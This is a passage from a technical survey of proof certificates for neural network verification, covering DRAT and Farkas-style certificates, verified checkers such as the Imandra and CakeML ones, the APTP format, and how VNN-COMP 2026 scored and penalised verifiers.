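In a bit-vector formula, a reader has to infer the number format from the shifts. *An SMT theory of fixed-point arithmetic* (Baranowski, He and colleagues, 2020) proposed a theory in which fixed-point numbers have their own type. Until then, each group working on fixed-point programs had defined the arithmetic in its own way, which made their methods hard to compare. Henzinger and colleagues say that quantised networks fit this theory very naturally, but that it had only prototype solvers, which could verify only small networks. The theory would let an auditor read the number format from a declaration, as the types in VNN-LIB 2.0 do.

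Integer programming is a more practical rival. It describes the network with linear inequalities over whole numbers, which a general optimisation solver can handle. Rounding fits well. The statement that q is s divided by 16 and rounded down is the same as

16·q ≤ s ≤ 16·q + 15

where q is an integer. Clipping takes extra variables that can only be 0 or 1 and that select which piece of the function applies. One inequality can cover a sum of 784 products that would take some 160,000 gates after bit-blasting.

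These inequalities describe integers without wrap-around, so someone has to show separately that no register overflows. The common optimisation solvers also calculate in floating point and accept solutions that violate constraints by a tiny amount. So although the formula is exact, the solver's calculations may not be, and an "unsat" verdict needs further checking.

### From a circuit to a checked proof

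Hardware engineers faced a similar problem with chip designs, and they have standard files for each stage of the work. The first stage is a circuit in the AIGER format, which contains only "and" gates and negations (plus memory cells for circuits that keep a state). An AIGER file numbers its signals 2, 4, 6 and so on, and adding 1 to a number negates the signal. The line

```
6 2 4
```

defines signal 6 as "signal 2 and signal 4".

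The second stage is a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which is a list of clauses. Each clause joins variables or negated variables with "or", and a solution must satisfy every clause. If variables 1, 2 and 3 stand for the three signals, the gate becomes three clauses:

```
-3 1 0
-3 2 0
3 -1 -2 0
```

A minus sign means "not", and the 0 ends the line. So variable 3 is true exactly when variables 1 and 2 are both true.

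The third stage is the proof. A SAT solver that answers "unsat" can write out the clauses it derived, usually in the DRAT format. For example, a proof that the four clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b" are unsatisfiable has two lines, the clause "a" and then the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. To check the first line, a checker assumes that a is false. The first clause then makes b true and the second makes it false, which is a contradiction, so a must be true. With a true, the other two clauses contradict each other, which justifies the empty clause. DRAT also permits steps that do not follow logically, provided they cannot turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. The checker only has to follow the steps, so it can be much smaller than the solver. Researchers have formally verified some of these checkers.

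For a quantised network the chain would have four links, and the strongest are those furthest from the network:

| Link | State for neural networks |
|---|---|
| Deployed integer code to bit-vector formula | Research tools write the formula, without a proof that it matches the code |
| Bit-vector formula to circuit | The SMT solver does this internally by bit-blasting |
| Circuit to CNF | A short, standard translation |
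| CNF to checked proof | Mature, with verified checkers |

A DRAT proof starts from the CNF formula, so if the solver's bit-blasting left out a carry, the proof could still pass the checker as a correct proof about the wrong formula. Neither of the experiments with Boolector reports any certificates. cvc5 also translates floating-point expressions into bit-vectors, so the same chain could in principle cover floating-point networks, but Henzinger and colleagues call the methods for such arithmetic extremely inefficient.

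### Certified results for binarised networks

The most complete toolchain so far is for binarised networks. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver, a proof format and a verified checker that all handle binarised neurons directly.

In their definition, a neuron's inputs are 0 or 1, its weights are 1 or −1, and its output is 1 if the weighted sum plus a constant is at least 0. Take a neuron x4 that is 1 when x1 − x2 + x3 − 1 ≥ 0. Because −x2 equals (not x2) − 1, the condition is the same as

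x1 + (not x2) + x3 ≥ 2

The neuron is on exactly when at least two of three statements are true. Every binarised neuron reduces to counting in this way, with no multiplication or rounding.

A CNF formula can express the counting, but it needs extra variables and clauses in proportion to the number of inputs. A network with a few hundred neurons can take millions of clauses. Yang and colleagues keep each neuron as a single line in the solver's input file. In their worked example, the formula is:

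```
p cnf 4 5
1 -2 0
-1 3 0
x 1 -2 -3 0
-4 0
b 1 -2 3 0 2 4 0
```

The last line is the neuron: at least 2 of x1, "not x2" and x3, with x4 as the output. The line that begins with `x` requires an odd number of x1, "not x2" and "not x3" to be true. The others are ordinary clauses. The solver counts how many of a neuron's inputs are true and how many are still undecided, and draws conclusions as soon as the counts permit. Here it can prove that no solution exists:

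1. x4 is false, so at most one of x1, "not x2" and x3 is true.
2. If x3 were true, x1 would be false and x2 true. The clause "x1 or not x2" forbids that, so x3 is false.
3. The clause "not x1 or x3" now makes x1 false, and "x1 or not x2" makes x2 false.
4. With all three false, "not x2" and "not x3" are both true. Two is an even number, which contradicts the `x` line.

Standard proof formats for SAT solvers have no step that derives a clause from a neuron, so the researchers added one to an existing format. Each of these steps gives the derived clause, the number of the neuron's line, and the facts that the solver used to simplify it. A translation program then adds hints that list the earlier clauses the checker needs for each step. The final checker, cake_xlrup-BNN, checks the steps about neurons itself, so a bug in the translator cannot make a wrong step pass.

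The team built the checker with CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and a formal proof covers the checker's machine code, so an auditor doesn't have to trust the solver, the translator or the compiler that built the checker.

Certification restricted the solver slightly. The team turned off a technique that replaces one variable with another inside a neuron, and limited the use of neurons in one simplification phase, because the proof format could not express those steps. Running benchmarks through the checking pipeline also exposed a bug. When a neuron's output was false, the solver reversed the signs of its inputs but did not update the records that determine when it rechecks the neuron, so it drew wrong conclusions. Yang and colleagues say this would have been hard to catch with conventional testing.

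The evaluation used 960 robustness queries, each of which asks whether flipping at most a given number of input bits changes the network's output. For 835 of them, a violating input exists and is easy to check. The other 125 are unsat and need a certificate. Each tool had 500 seconds per query, and the average times in the table count a failure as 1,000 seconds.

| Solver and checker | Solved | Average time to solve | Certified | Average time with checking |
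|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL with cake_lpr (CNF) | 77 | 478 s | 77 | 874 s |
| RoundingSat with VeriPB (integer inequalities) | 123 | 72 s | 67 | 1,068 s |
| Yang and colleagues' solver and checker | 125 | 16 s | 124 | 60 s |

The new tools certified 124 of 125 verdicts, but checking raised the average time from 16 to 60 seconds. RoundingSat settled almost every query, but its checker confirmed little more than half of them in time, so a fast solver is not enough for an auditor. Yang and colleagues did not test the formally verified version of that checker.

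### Counting the violations

Since 835 of the 960 queries had violations, a yes-or-no answer is often a poor measure of how safe a network is. Yang and colleagues also estimate how many inputs violate the claim. Their program adds random `x` lines to the formula, each of which removes about half of the solutions. After m such lines, only a small number n of solutions remain, and the estimate is n·2^m. With their settings, the estimate has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number.

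A certificate for an estimate lists the solutions the program found and the number of random lines it added. The checker tests each solution, then uses the solver and the proof checker from the previous experiment to confirm that there are no others. A machine-checked proof covers the probability guarantee but assumes that the random choices really were random, so an auditor might want to supply the random numbers.

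The tools certified 827 of the 960 counts within 5,000 seconds per query, compared with 41 for the earlier CNF-based approach. That approach could calculate 663 counts, but its certificates had to record a value for every extra variable in the encoding and became too large to check. Writing certificates only slightly reduced the number of counts the new program finished, from 868 to 832.

### Matching the formula to the device

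Yang and colleagues' tools start from a formula, so the certificate does not cover the step from the network to its encoding. This step is easier to check for a binarised network than for most others, because each neuron is one line and a short script could compare the signs in the file with the stored weights. Any step that turns a photograph into input bits needs a separate check. Binarised networks are uncommon in practice, as Henzinger and colleagues point out, so few auditors will be able to use this pipeline soon.

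When a network uses several bits per value, it is harder to check that the formula matches the network running on the device. The formula has to reproduce the device's rounding, the point where the bias is added, the width of each register, and whether a register wraps around or stops at its largest value. Alsmann and colleagues add that converting a trained network to integers usually involves other steps besides rounding, such as rescaling the weights first. An auditor should therefore ask for the integer weights and the code that runs them, since the original weights and a description of the conversion leave too much open to interpretation.

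This comparison is much sharper for integers than for floating point because it needs no tolerance. If the auditor runs the device and evaluates the formula on the same inputs, a difference of a single unit proves that they don't match. Agreement on many random inputs is weaker evidence, because mismatches can be rare. The 3-bit version of the example network differs from the 8-bit one at only 2 of its 25 inputs, and in a larger network the share could be tiny. It makes sense to test the extremes too, where registers are most likely to overflow. Generating the formula from the device's source code with a software verifier would be better, but the auditor would then depend on the tool to translate the code correctly.

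For a small integer controller, a bit-vector formula with a checked proof is probably the strongest evidence an auditor can get today, since the arithmetic is exact and the checkers are mature. The experiments on image classifiers with several bits per value handled at most a few thousand neurons. A developer with a larger network might have to use integer programming, or interval bounds computed in the device's own arithmetic, which need no solver but fail to prove some true properties.

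## Proof certificates for ReLU networks

DRAT proofs cover formulas over single bits, but most verifiers treat a ReLU network as a function on real numbers, so an auditor needs another kind of certificate to check their "unsat" verdicts. The verifier Marabou can write one as a tree. Each fork fixes one ReLU as on or off, and each leaf holds a multiplier for each linear equation in the problem. At each leaf, a checker multiplies the equations by these numbers, adds them up and confirms that the resulting equation cannot hold. The checker does not need to search or run the code that found the multipliers.

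### Three leaves for the example network

The query for the two-input network asks for inputs between 0 and 1 with y ≥ 1.25. In Marabou's encoding, each ReLU has three variables: its input b, its output h, and the difference a = h − b, which is never negative. The network becomes five equations:

- E1: x1 + x2 − 1 − b1 = 0
- E2: x1 − x2 − b2 = 0
- E3: h1 + h2 − y = 0
- E4: h1 − b1 − a1 = 0
- E5: h2 − b2 − a2 = 0

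Every variable also has a lower and an upper limit. The query gives the limits on x1 and x2 and the lower limit on y. Interval bounds give the rest, so b1 and b2 lie between −1 and 1, h1 and h2 between 0 and 1, and a1 and a2 between 0 and 2.

In a branch where a ReLU is off, the upper limits of its h and b drop to 0. Where the ReLU is on, the upper limit of a drops to 0 and the lower limit of b rises to 0. Only the limits change from branch to branch, not the equations.

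| Leaf | Multipliers for E1 to E5 | Sum of the multiplied equations | Largest value within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 off | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | h1 + h2 − y | 0 + 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 |
| h1 on, h2 off | 1, 0, 1, −1, 0 | x1 + x2 − 1 + h2 + a1 − y | 1 + 1 − 1 + 0 + 0 − 1.25 = −0.25 |
| both on | 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 | 2·x1 − 1 + a1 + a2 − y | 2 − 1 + 0 + 0 − 1.25 = −0.25 |

To check the middle row by hand, add E1 and E3 and subtract E4:

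(x1 + x2 − 1 − b1) + (h1 + h2 − y) − (h1 − b1 − a1) = x1 + x2 − 1 + h2 + a1 − y

Each bracket on the left is 0, so the right side must be 0 too. The right side is largest when every variable with a plus sign is at its upper limit and every variable with a minus sign is at its lower limit. In this branch h2 and a1 are at most 0, so that maximum is −0.25. The right side therefore cannot be 0, and the branch contains no violation. Together, the three rows prove that y is at most 1 in every branch, which contradicts y ≥ 1.25.

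The Farkas lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints in a branch have no solution. In the version that Isac and colleagues use, the multipliers prove a branch unsat if

Σ (c_i · u_i, where c_i > 0) + Σ (c_i · l_i, where c_i < 0) < 0

Here c_i is the coefficient of variable i in the summed equation, and l_i and u_i are that variable's limits.

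The checker also has to confirm that each fork in the tree splits on a ReLU in the network and that both branches are present. If someone deleted the last row of the table, the other two rows would still pass, but the certificate would not cover any input that turns both ReLUs on.

### Where the multipliers come from

Marabou solves each branch with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems that repeatedly combines equations. These combinations tighten the limits on the variables, and Marabou records which combination produced each limit. When a variable's lower limit exceeds its upper limit, the difference between the two records gives the multipliers for that leaf. Most of the certificate therefore comes from work the solver already does.

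*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced proof certificates for "unsat" verdicts from the Marabou verifier, and reported that no other neural network verifier was known to produce them. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, Marabou produced a certificate in almost all cases, which added 5.7% to its running time on average. Checking a certificate was usually much faster than solving the query. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a built-in checker that runs after each "unsat" verdict, and notes that proof mode supports only some of Marabou's features.

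Multipliers alone can't justify every step. For example, the first leaf uses the limit h2 ≤ 1. Equation E2 implies that b2 is at most 1, but the linear constraints still allow h2 to be larger than b2. Proving h2 ≤ 1 also requires the rule that a ReLU's output cannot exceed a positive upper limit on its input. Marabou derives many such limits during a search and stores each as a lemma, with the multipliers and rule used to derive it.

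Because Marabou calculates in floating point, some of the multipliers it finds are wrong. According to *PICID* (2025), Marabou tests each vector of multipliers before recording it. If the test fails, Marabou marks the branch as "delegated", meaning an external solver with more stable arithmetic has to settle the branch. An auditor should search a certificate for delegated branches, because they contain no evidence.

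### A checker with its own proof

Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that also uses floating point, and nobody has proved it correct. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced it with a checker that has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the proof covers the same program that runs. The new checker calculates with exact numbers, so rounding does not affect the check.

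The proof works through the tree from the leaves up. At a leaf, it uses one direction of the Farkas lemma, that valid multipliers rule out a solution. At a fork, it shows that any solution to the parent's problem would also solve one of the two children's problems. So if the checker accepts every leaf, the problem at the root has no solution.

The team tested both checkers on two sets of queries. One set concerns a network with 137 ReLUs that predicts collisions between two vehicles, and the other concerns a robot controller with 32 ReLUs. The team used only proofs smaller than 5 megabytes, which left 276 of 293 for the vehicles and 180 of 213 for the robot. Both checkers accepted every proof, but one took much longer than the other.

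| Average time per query | Vehicles | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou solves the query | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Built-in checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

The Imandra checker takes more than four times as long to check a proof as Marabou takes to find it. Part of that time goes to exact arithmetic. The checker is probably also slowed by storing vectors as plain lists, which are convenient for proofs but slow to run, so it could be made faster.

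A more serious restriction is that Desmartin and colleagues switched off the lemmas about ReLU bounds, because the checker covers only forks and leaf multipliers. Marabou uses these lemmas to avoid splitting, so for harder networks an auditor would currently have to choose between the faster search and the verified checker. Isac and colleagues plan to extend the checker to cover lemmas.

### The size of a proof

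The 5.7% overhead in the 2022 experiment is for time and does not include memory use. When Isac and colleagues repeated the ACAS Xu test in 2025 with a 16-gigabyte limit, Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of 180 queries. An average proof held about 302,000 vectors. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and 5 outputs, so each vector has 605 multipliers, and a proof written out in full would contain about 180 million numbers, compared with about 13,000 weights in the network.

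Most of these vectors belong to lemmas that Marabou learned but never needed. To find those lemmas, Isac and colleagues start from a leaf, note which limits its sum uses, and keep the lemmas that produced those limits. They then do the same for the proofs of the lemmas they kept, and remove any lemma that this tracing doesn't reach.

The second step uses spare margin to drop lemmas. Suppose that Marabou had started with the limit h2 ≤ 1.2 and learned h2 ≤ 1 from a lemma. With the looser limit, the sum in the first leaf of the example rises from −0.25 to −0.05, which is still negative, so the leaf doesn't need the lemma. For each vector, the algorithm drops lemmas, starting with those that matter least, until the margin runs out. As printed, it also drops a lemma that would use up the margin exactly. This would leave a leaf's sum at 0, which proves nothing, so the comparison should be strict.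 A checker would reject such a leaf, so the program that shrinks proofs doesn't need to be trusted either.

The table compares proofs before and after both steps, averaged over the queries that every variant solved. Checking times are for Marabou's built-in checker.

| Benchmark | Neurons per network | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking before | Checking after | Change in solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
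| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s | +10.7% |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 65 to 198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s | +6.9% |
| CORA (handwritten digits) | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s | +23.9% |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 112 | 55,343 | 34,852 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s | −1.9% |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s | +5.4% |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s | +1.7% |

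On the CORA networks, the largest tested, checking the original proofs took longer than solving the queries. Smaller proofs also let Marabou finish more queries. With both steps, it proved 104 ACAS Xu queries unsat, up from 82, and ran out of memory on 11, down from 57. Tracing alone did slightly better on this benchmark, proving 107 queries unsat with no memory failures, although 29 queries timed out.

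Even so, the team tested only four VNN-COMP benchmarks, which were all that the proof-producing version of Marabou could reasonably handle. On one ACAS Xu query, Marabou either failed to certify its verdict or ran out of memory, just as it had in 2022. The researchers suspect that its arithmetic is unstable on that query, so asking for a certificate may have exposed an unreliable verdict.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes another way to shrink the evidence. It stores multipliers as exact fractions and proves that a contradiction in d variables never needs more than d + 1 constraints. The middle leaf of the example reaches this limit when written in terms of x1 and x2 alone, because it combines three constraints, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 and x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ 1.25. A leaf of a large network might therefore need only a small part of its 605 multipliers,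 but the bound grows with the number of variables, so it helps most after the hidden variables have been eliminated.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes preliminary work on splitting a proof into two parts. One shows that a smaller, simplified network satisfies the claim, and the other shows that the simplification is safe. For instance, when the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the single-neuron network 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) is never below y and never exceeds 4. A proof about this network would be enough to show that y stays below 5, but the network is far too coarse for the limit of 1.25. The approach saves work only when the simplified network is precise enough for the claim.

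### Trees without multipliers

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), went further and left out the multipliers altogether. Their format, called APTP for "activation pattern tree proof", records only which ReLUs the verifier fixed in each leaf. It borrows its notation from SMT-LIB, as VNN-LIB does. For the example network, after the declarations and the query, the whole proof would be:

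```
(assert (or
  (and (< N_1 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0) (< N_2 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0) (>= N_2 0))))
```

N_1 and N_2 stand for the inputs of the two ReLUs, so each `and` line is one leaf. The file contains no weights because the checker reads the network from the ONNX file.

The checker, APTPchecker, first tests that the leaves form a complete tree. It then builds an optimisation problem for each leaf from the network, the query and the leaf's conditions, and uses the commercial solver Gurobi to check whether the problem has a solution. If none of these problems has a solution, APTPchecker certifies the verdict.

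ReLUs that a leaf leaves open need a variable s that can only be 0 or 1. In the first leaf h2 is still open, and since b2 lies between −1 and 1, the constraints are:

- h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ b2
- h2 ≤ s
- h2 ≤ b2 + 1 − s

With s = 0 the output must be 0, and with s = 1 it must equal b2. Gurobi either tries both possibilities or rules one out early.

Writing a proof in this format takes little work because many verifiers split on ReLUs, and each only has to log its splits, whatever other steps it takes. Duong and colleagues added the format to three verifiers, Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. The main experiment used 400 robustness queries on 16 image networks with up to 3,920 neurons and 1.7 million parameters, with 1,000 seconds for solving, writing the proof and checking it. NeuralSAT with APTPchecker completed 363 queries, and Marabou with its own checker completed 70. On the convolutional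 half of the benchmark, they completed 177 and 1, respectively.

These numbers compare two pairs of programs, and Marabou is the slower verifier. Duong and colleagues compared the checkers alone in a smaller test, using proofs from 54 queries that Marabou had solved. The longest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's checker and 38 seconds with APTPchecker. Their slides give Marabou's checker a mean of 4 seconds and a median of 204, which is impossible because a median of 204 would make the mean at least 102. If the mean and median headings are swapped, Marabou's checker has a mean of 204 seconds and a median of 4, and APTPchecker has a mean of 9 and a median of 3. The checkers would then take similar times on easy proofs, but Marabou's would be much slower on hard ones.

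In exchange for this speed, the auditor gets weaker evidence. The leaves of NeuralSAT's proofs left about 600 ReLUs undecided on average, so APTPchecker has to do a lot of verification itself. Even a proof with a single leaf and no splits would be valid, and the checker would then solve the original query from scratch. Proofs from α,β-CROWN had more leaves, with an average of 230 compared to NeuralSAT's 95, but each leaf left fewer ReLUs undecided.

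The auditor also has to trust Gurobi, a large closed-source program that calculates in floating point. Duong and colleagues suggest running several solvers to guard against errors. For leaves that are purely linear problems, the auditor could also get multipliers from the solver and check them in exact arithmetic.

APTPchecker has about 800 lines of Python, compared with more than 20,000 for a typical verifier, and its algorithm has a correctness argument on paper. To check the code, the researchers ran CrossHair, a tool that explores a program's possible paths, on a reduced version of about 100 lines that omitted the optimisations and replaced Gurobi with a simple sum. CrossHair confirmed the expected behaviour on 58 paths before reaching its time limit. This is useful testing, but it gives much weaker assurance than Imandra's proof, which covers the checker that actually runs.

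### Bound propagation on a graphics processor

Ten of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026 ran on machines with graphics processors (GPUs), and Marabou did not enter. Many of the fastest verifiers rely on linear bound propagation, which is harder to certify than simplex.

The example network shows why. When b lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(b) is at most (b + 1)/2, the line through (−1, 0) and (1, 1). So h1 is at most (x1 + x2)/2 and h2 is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x2 and gives y ≤ x1 + 0.5 ≤ 1.5. This is tighter than the bound of 2 from plain intervals, but the verifier still has to split to get below 1.25.

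A certificate for this calculation would have to show that each line lies above its ReLU over the range of b, which depends on the bounds in earlier layers. Marabou's multipliers alone can't express that, because the line is a new inequality about a non-linear function. Isac and colleagues call support for such steps "inherently more complex" and leave it to future work.

A full certificate would also be large, because it would need the bounding lines for every undecided neuron in every branch. α,β-CROWN adjusts these lines by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound, and it processes many branches in parallel. Many of these calculations run in 32-bit arithmetic, so a proof that barely succeeds on the GPU may fail when an exact checker repeats it.

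None of this is an obstacle in principle. Once a checker has accepted the lines, the rest of the calculation is a weighted sum of linear inequalities, as in a Farkas proof. The rational certificates described above include a type that shows in exact fractions that each new bound follows from earlier ones. An APTP proof avoids the issue because it records only the splits and leaves the bounds to the checker.

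Researchers can also prove a bounding method correct once instead of certifying each run. Experts write these proofs by hand for every new method, but a talk at SPLASH (2025), a programming languages conference, presented a way to automate them for arbitrary network architectures. Such a proof protects against mistakes in the mathematics, but unlike a certificate, it would not catch a bug in the GPU code or a rounding error during a particular run.

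### From the certificate back to the model file

A certificate that passes its check proves that a set of equations and bounds has no solution. An auditor still has to confirm that this set correctly represents the ONNX file and the query.

Marabou generates the equations, starting limits and list of ReLUs at the root of its certificate, and the checker accepts them without verifying them. If a bug in Marabou's interval bounds had set the upper limit of h2 to 0.5, the first leaf of the example would pass with a sum of −0.75, although h2 can reach 1. Desmartin and colleagues' theorem would still hold, but for a problem that doesn't describe the network. An auditor should therefore recompute the starting limits and compare the equations with the model file. The comparison is easy for fully connected networks. In the example, E1 to E3 contain the same eight numbers as the initializers in the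 ONNX file, and a short script could check the 13,000 weights of an ACAS Xu network in the same way.

Marabou may also produce no certificate for a query it finds "unsat" during preprocessing, before the search begins. This happened with some of Desmartin and colleagues' queries. Such queries are often the easiest, so an auditor could rerun them with another tool.

APTPchecker builds its constraints directly from the ONNX file, so its certificate can't contain a mistranslated weight. The checker can still misread the file, and it supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. *TorchLean* (2026) is more thorough. It defines the meaning of a network once, in the widely used theorem prover Lean, and checks the bounds and certificates that external solvers export against that definition. The auditor doesn't have to trust the solvers, only Lean and a small checker. The auditor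 also needs to know that the definition in Lean matches the exported model, which brings back the question of what an ONNX operator means.

Rounding can affect both the multipliers in a certificate and the checker's arithmetic. The multipliers don't have to be exact. If Marabou had written −0.999 instead of −1 for E4 in the middle leaf, b1 and h1 would no longer cancel, but because their limits are known, the sum would still be at most −0.249. The checker does have to calculate this sum correctly, and a checker that uses floating point may get the sign wrong when the sum is very close to 0.

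Even an exact checker doesn't account for rounding when the network runs, but an auditor can allow for it with a safety margin. A Farkas certificate makes that margin easy to read. The three vectors for the example also prove that y stays below 1.001, because every sum is at most −0.001 with that limit, so the auditor doesn't need to rerun the verifier with a tighter one.

### Formats in use and plans for a common one

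Researchers now use at least four formats, including the three described above and Alethe, which general SMT solvers already use. *PICID* translates Marabou's proofs into Alethe. An Alethe file lists the query's constraints as assumptions and then derives the contradiction step by step, using one kind of step to apply the Farkas lemma. An auditor can check the file with existing programs that contain nothing specific to neural networks.

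| Format | Contents of a leaf | Where the weights are | How the checker confirms a leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's proof tree | Multipliers | In the certificate | Adds up the equations, in floating point (built-in) or exactly (Imandra) |
| Alethe | Farkas step, then logical steps | In the certificate, as assumptions | Checks each step with a general SMT proof checker |
| Rational certificates | Multipliers as fractions | In the certificate, as constraints | Adds up the constraints exactly |
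| APTP | The on/off pattern | In the ONNX file | Solves an optimisation problem with Gurobi |

APTP is the closest to a common format in practice, since three verifiers can already write it and it keeps the weights out of the proof, much as VNN-LIB keeps them out of the query. Its main weakness for an auditor is that every check depends on an optimisation solver. A standard could sensibly start from an APTP-style tree and let a verifier attach multipliers or bounds to a leaf where it has them. A checker could then verify those leaves with arithmetic and use a solver only for the rest.

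VNN-LIB has no standard certificate yet, although Roy and colleagues report proposals for one. In VNN-COMP 2026, an "unsat" verdict earned the same 10 points as a counterexample, so entrants had little reason to give up speed for certificates. The organisers see mandatory proofs only as a longer-term goal.

A standard would also have to specify how a proof refers to a neuron. In APTP, N_4 is the fourth ReLU by some numbering, and two programs could easily number the neurons differently in a convolutional layer with thousands of them. The hidden-node declarations in VNN-LIB 2.0 could settle this. A mismatch in an APTP proof could not make a false claim pass, because a tree of on/off splits covers every case whichever ReLUs it names. The checker would only fail to close some of the leaves.

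## The yearly verification competition as a test of verdicts

VNN-LIB has no standard certificate, so an auditor who wants to check an "unsat" verdict usually has to run a second verifier. VNN-COMP does this on a large scale. In 2026 its organisers ran 13 verifiers on 3,618 problems, each consisting of a model file, a query and a time limit.

Entrants submit scripts that install and start their tools, and the organisers run them on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. VNN-COMP requires benchmark proposers to supply a way to generate new problems from a random seed. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that entrants choose their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final problems. This makes it harder to tune a tool to particular queries.

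Six of the 2026 report's nine authors also belong to teams that entered a tool. But the organisers publish the results and scoring scripts, and this year they released the evaluation platform, which anyone can run on their own server. The time limits add up to 147.5 hours, so an auditor with one machine could run a verifier on the whole competition in about six days.

### Points, penalties and the burden of proof

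A tool earns 10 points for a correct "sat" or "unsat", loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. A tool with a negative total scores 0, so once its total is far below zero, further mistakes on that benchmark don't lower its score.

The penalty is severe but still leaves room for guessing. If a tool's answer has probability p of being right, giving it pays off on average when

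10·p > 150·(1 − p)

which means p above 15/16, or about 94%. An auditor would want much more certainty than that from something called a proof.

One entrant, SobolBox, returns "unsat" without proving it. It runs the network on evenly spread sample inputs, uses optimisation to push the outputs as high and as low as it can, and returns "unsat" if the resulting range contains no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts high-confidence but unsound. On the LinearizeNN benchmark, SobolBox returned 59 "unsat" verdicts and one valid counterexample, and scored the full 100. On cGAN, a set of image-generating networks, it got 19 answers right and two wrong, and scored 0.

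When tools disagree, the organisers test the counterexample from the tool that returned "sat". If it is valid, that tool gets 10 points and every tool that returned "unsat" loses 150. If it is invalid or missing, the tool that returned "sat" loses 150. A tool that wrongly returns "unsat" therefore loses points only if another entrant finds a violation, and if every tool wrongly returns "unsat", they all get 10 points.

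### Counterexamples that almost work

Earlier competitions allowed for rounding differences between machines with a small tolerance, but a tolerance can change the question.

The two-input example network never outputs more than 1, so the query y ≥ 1.00005 is unsat. Suppose a tool returns the counterexample (1, 0.5), where y is exactly 1. A checker with a tolerance of 0.0001 would accept it, because y is only 0.00005 below the limit. The checker has in effect replaced the query with y ≥ 0.99995, which is sat. As Ladner and colleagues point out, two tools could then give opposite answers and both be counted as correct.

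In 2026 the organisers checked the input against the query with no tolerance. They then ran the network on it in ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ignoring any output that the tool had reported. There are three possible results:

| Input | Output in the reference run | Points for the "sat" verdict | Effect on tools that returned "unsat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the query exactly | Satisfies the query exactly | 10 | They lose 150 |
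| Satisfies the query exactly | Misses by at most 0.0001 | 10 | None |
| Anything else | Anything else | −150 | None |

The counterexample (1, 0.5) belongs in the middle row. The input (1.00005, 0.5) belongs in the bottom row because x1 exceeds its limit of 1, even though the output of 1.0001 satisfies y ≥ 1.00005.

The new rule stops an almost-valid counterexample from overturning a correct proof, but the organisers still give points for both answers. This seems to have happened in the cruise-control benchmark, which has 50 problems. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, earned points for 34 proofs, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each earned points for 17 violations. That makes 51 answers, so the organisers must have accepted opposite answers to at least one problem. An auditor should treat a counterexample that passes only with the tolerance as "unknown".

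Even when an input passes the check exactly, the result depends on how one program rounds. If rounding lifts an output just above a limit, a verifier that correctly proved the claim over the real numbers loses 150 points. The organisers also run the check on the processor of the machine each entrant chose, so the same input could in principle be classified differently for different entrants. Ladner and colleagues present the rule as a compromise that makes borderline results reproducible but does not settle what counts as a violation in general.

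### What the error counts mix together

Eight tools received penalties in 2026, all in the regular track.

| Tool | Errors | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 errors on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
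| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The organisers list these numbers under "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE means counterexample. The counts therefore combine false proofs, false alarms, and correct "sat" verdicts with an unusable counterexample. False proofs are the most serious for an auditor, because the other two can be caught by testing the counterexample.

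Agate's developer, David Shriver, attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The results on safeNLP, the sentence-classification benchmark, fit this explanation. There, 662 problems have violations and Agate received 661 penalties, so most of its verdicts were probably right. On the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf, however, Agate received 15 penalties and α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 claims. If those proofs are right, at most seven claims are false, so at least eight of Agate's answers were false alarms, which the bug doesn't explain.

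NeuralSAT's errors are harder to classify. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 1,080 safeNLP problems, proving 418 properties and finding 662 violations. NeuralSAT earned points for 390 proofs, so at most 28 of its 86 errors can be on properties that hold, and at least 58 must be on problems with a real violation. On those problems, NeuralSAT either returned "unsat", which would be a false proof, or returned "sat" with an invalid counterexample. The totals don't show which, but an auditor could check the published result files.

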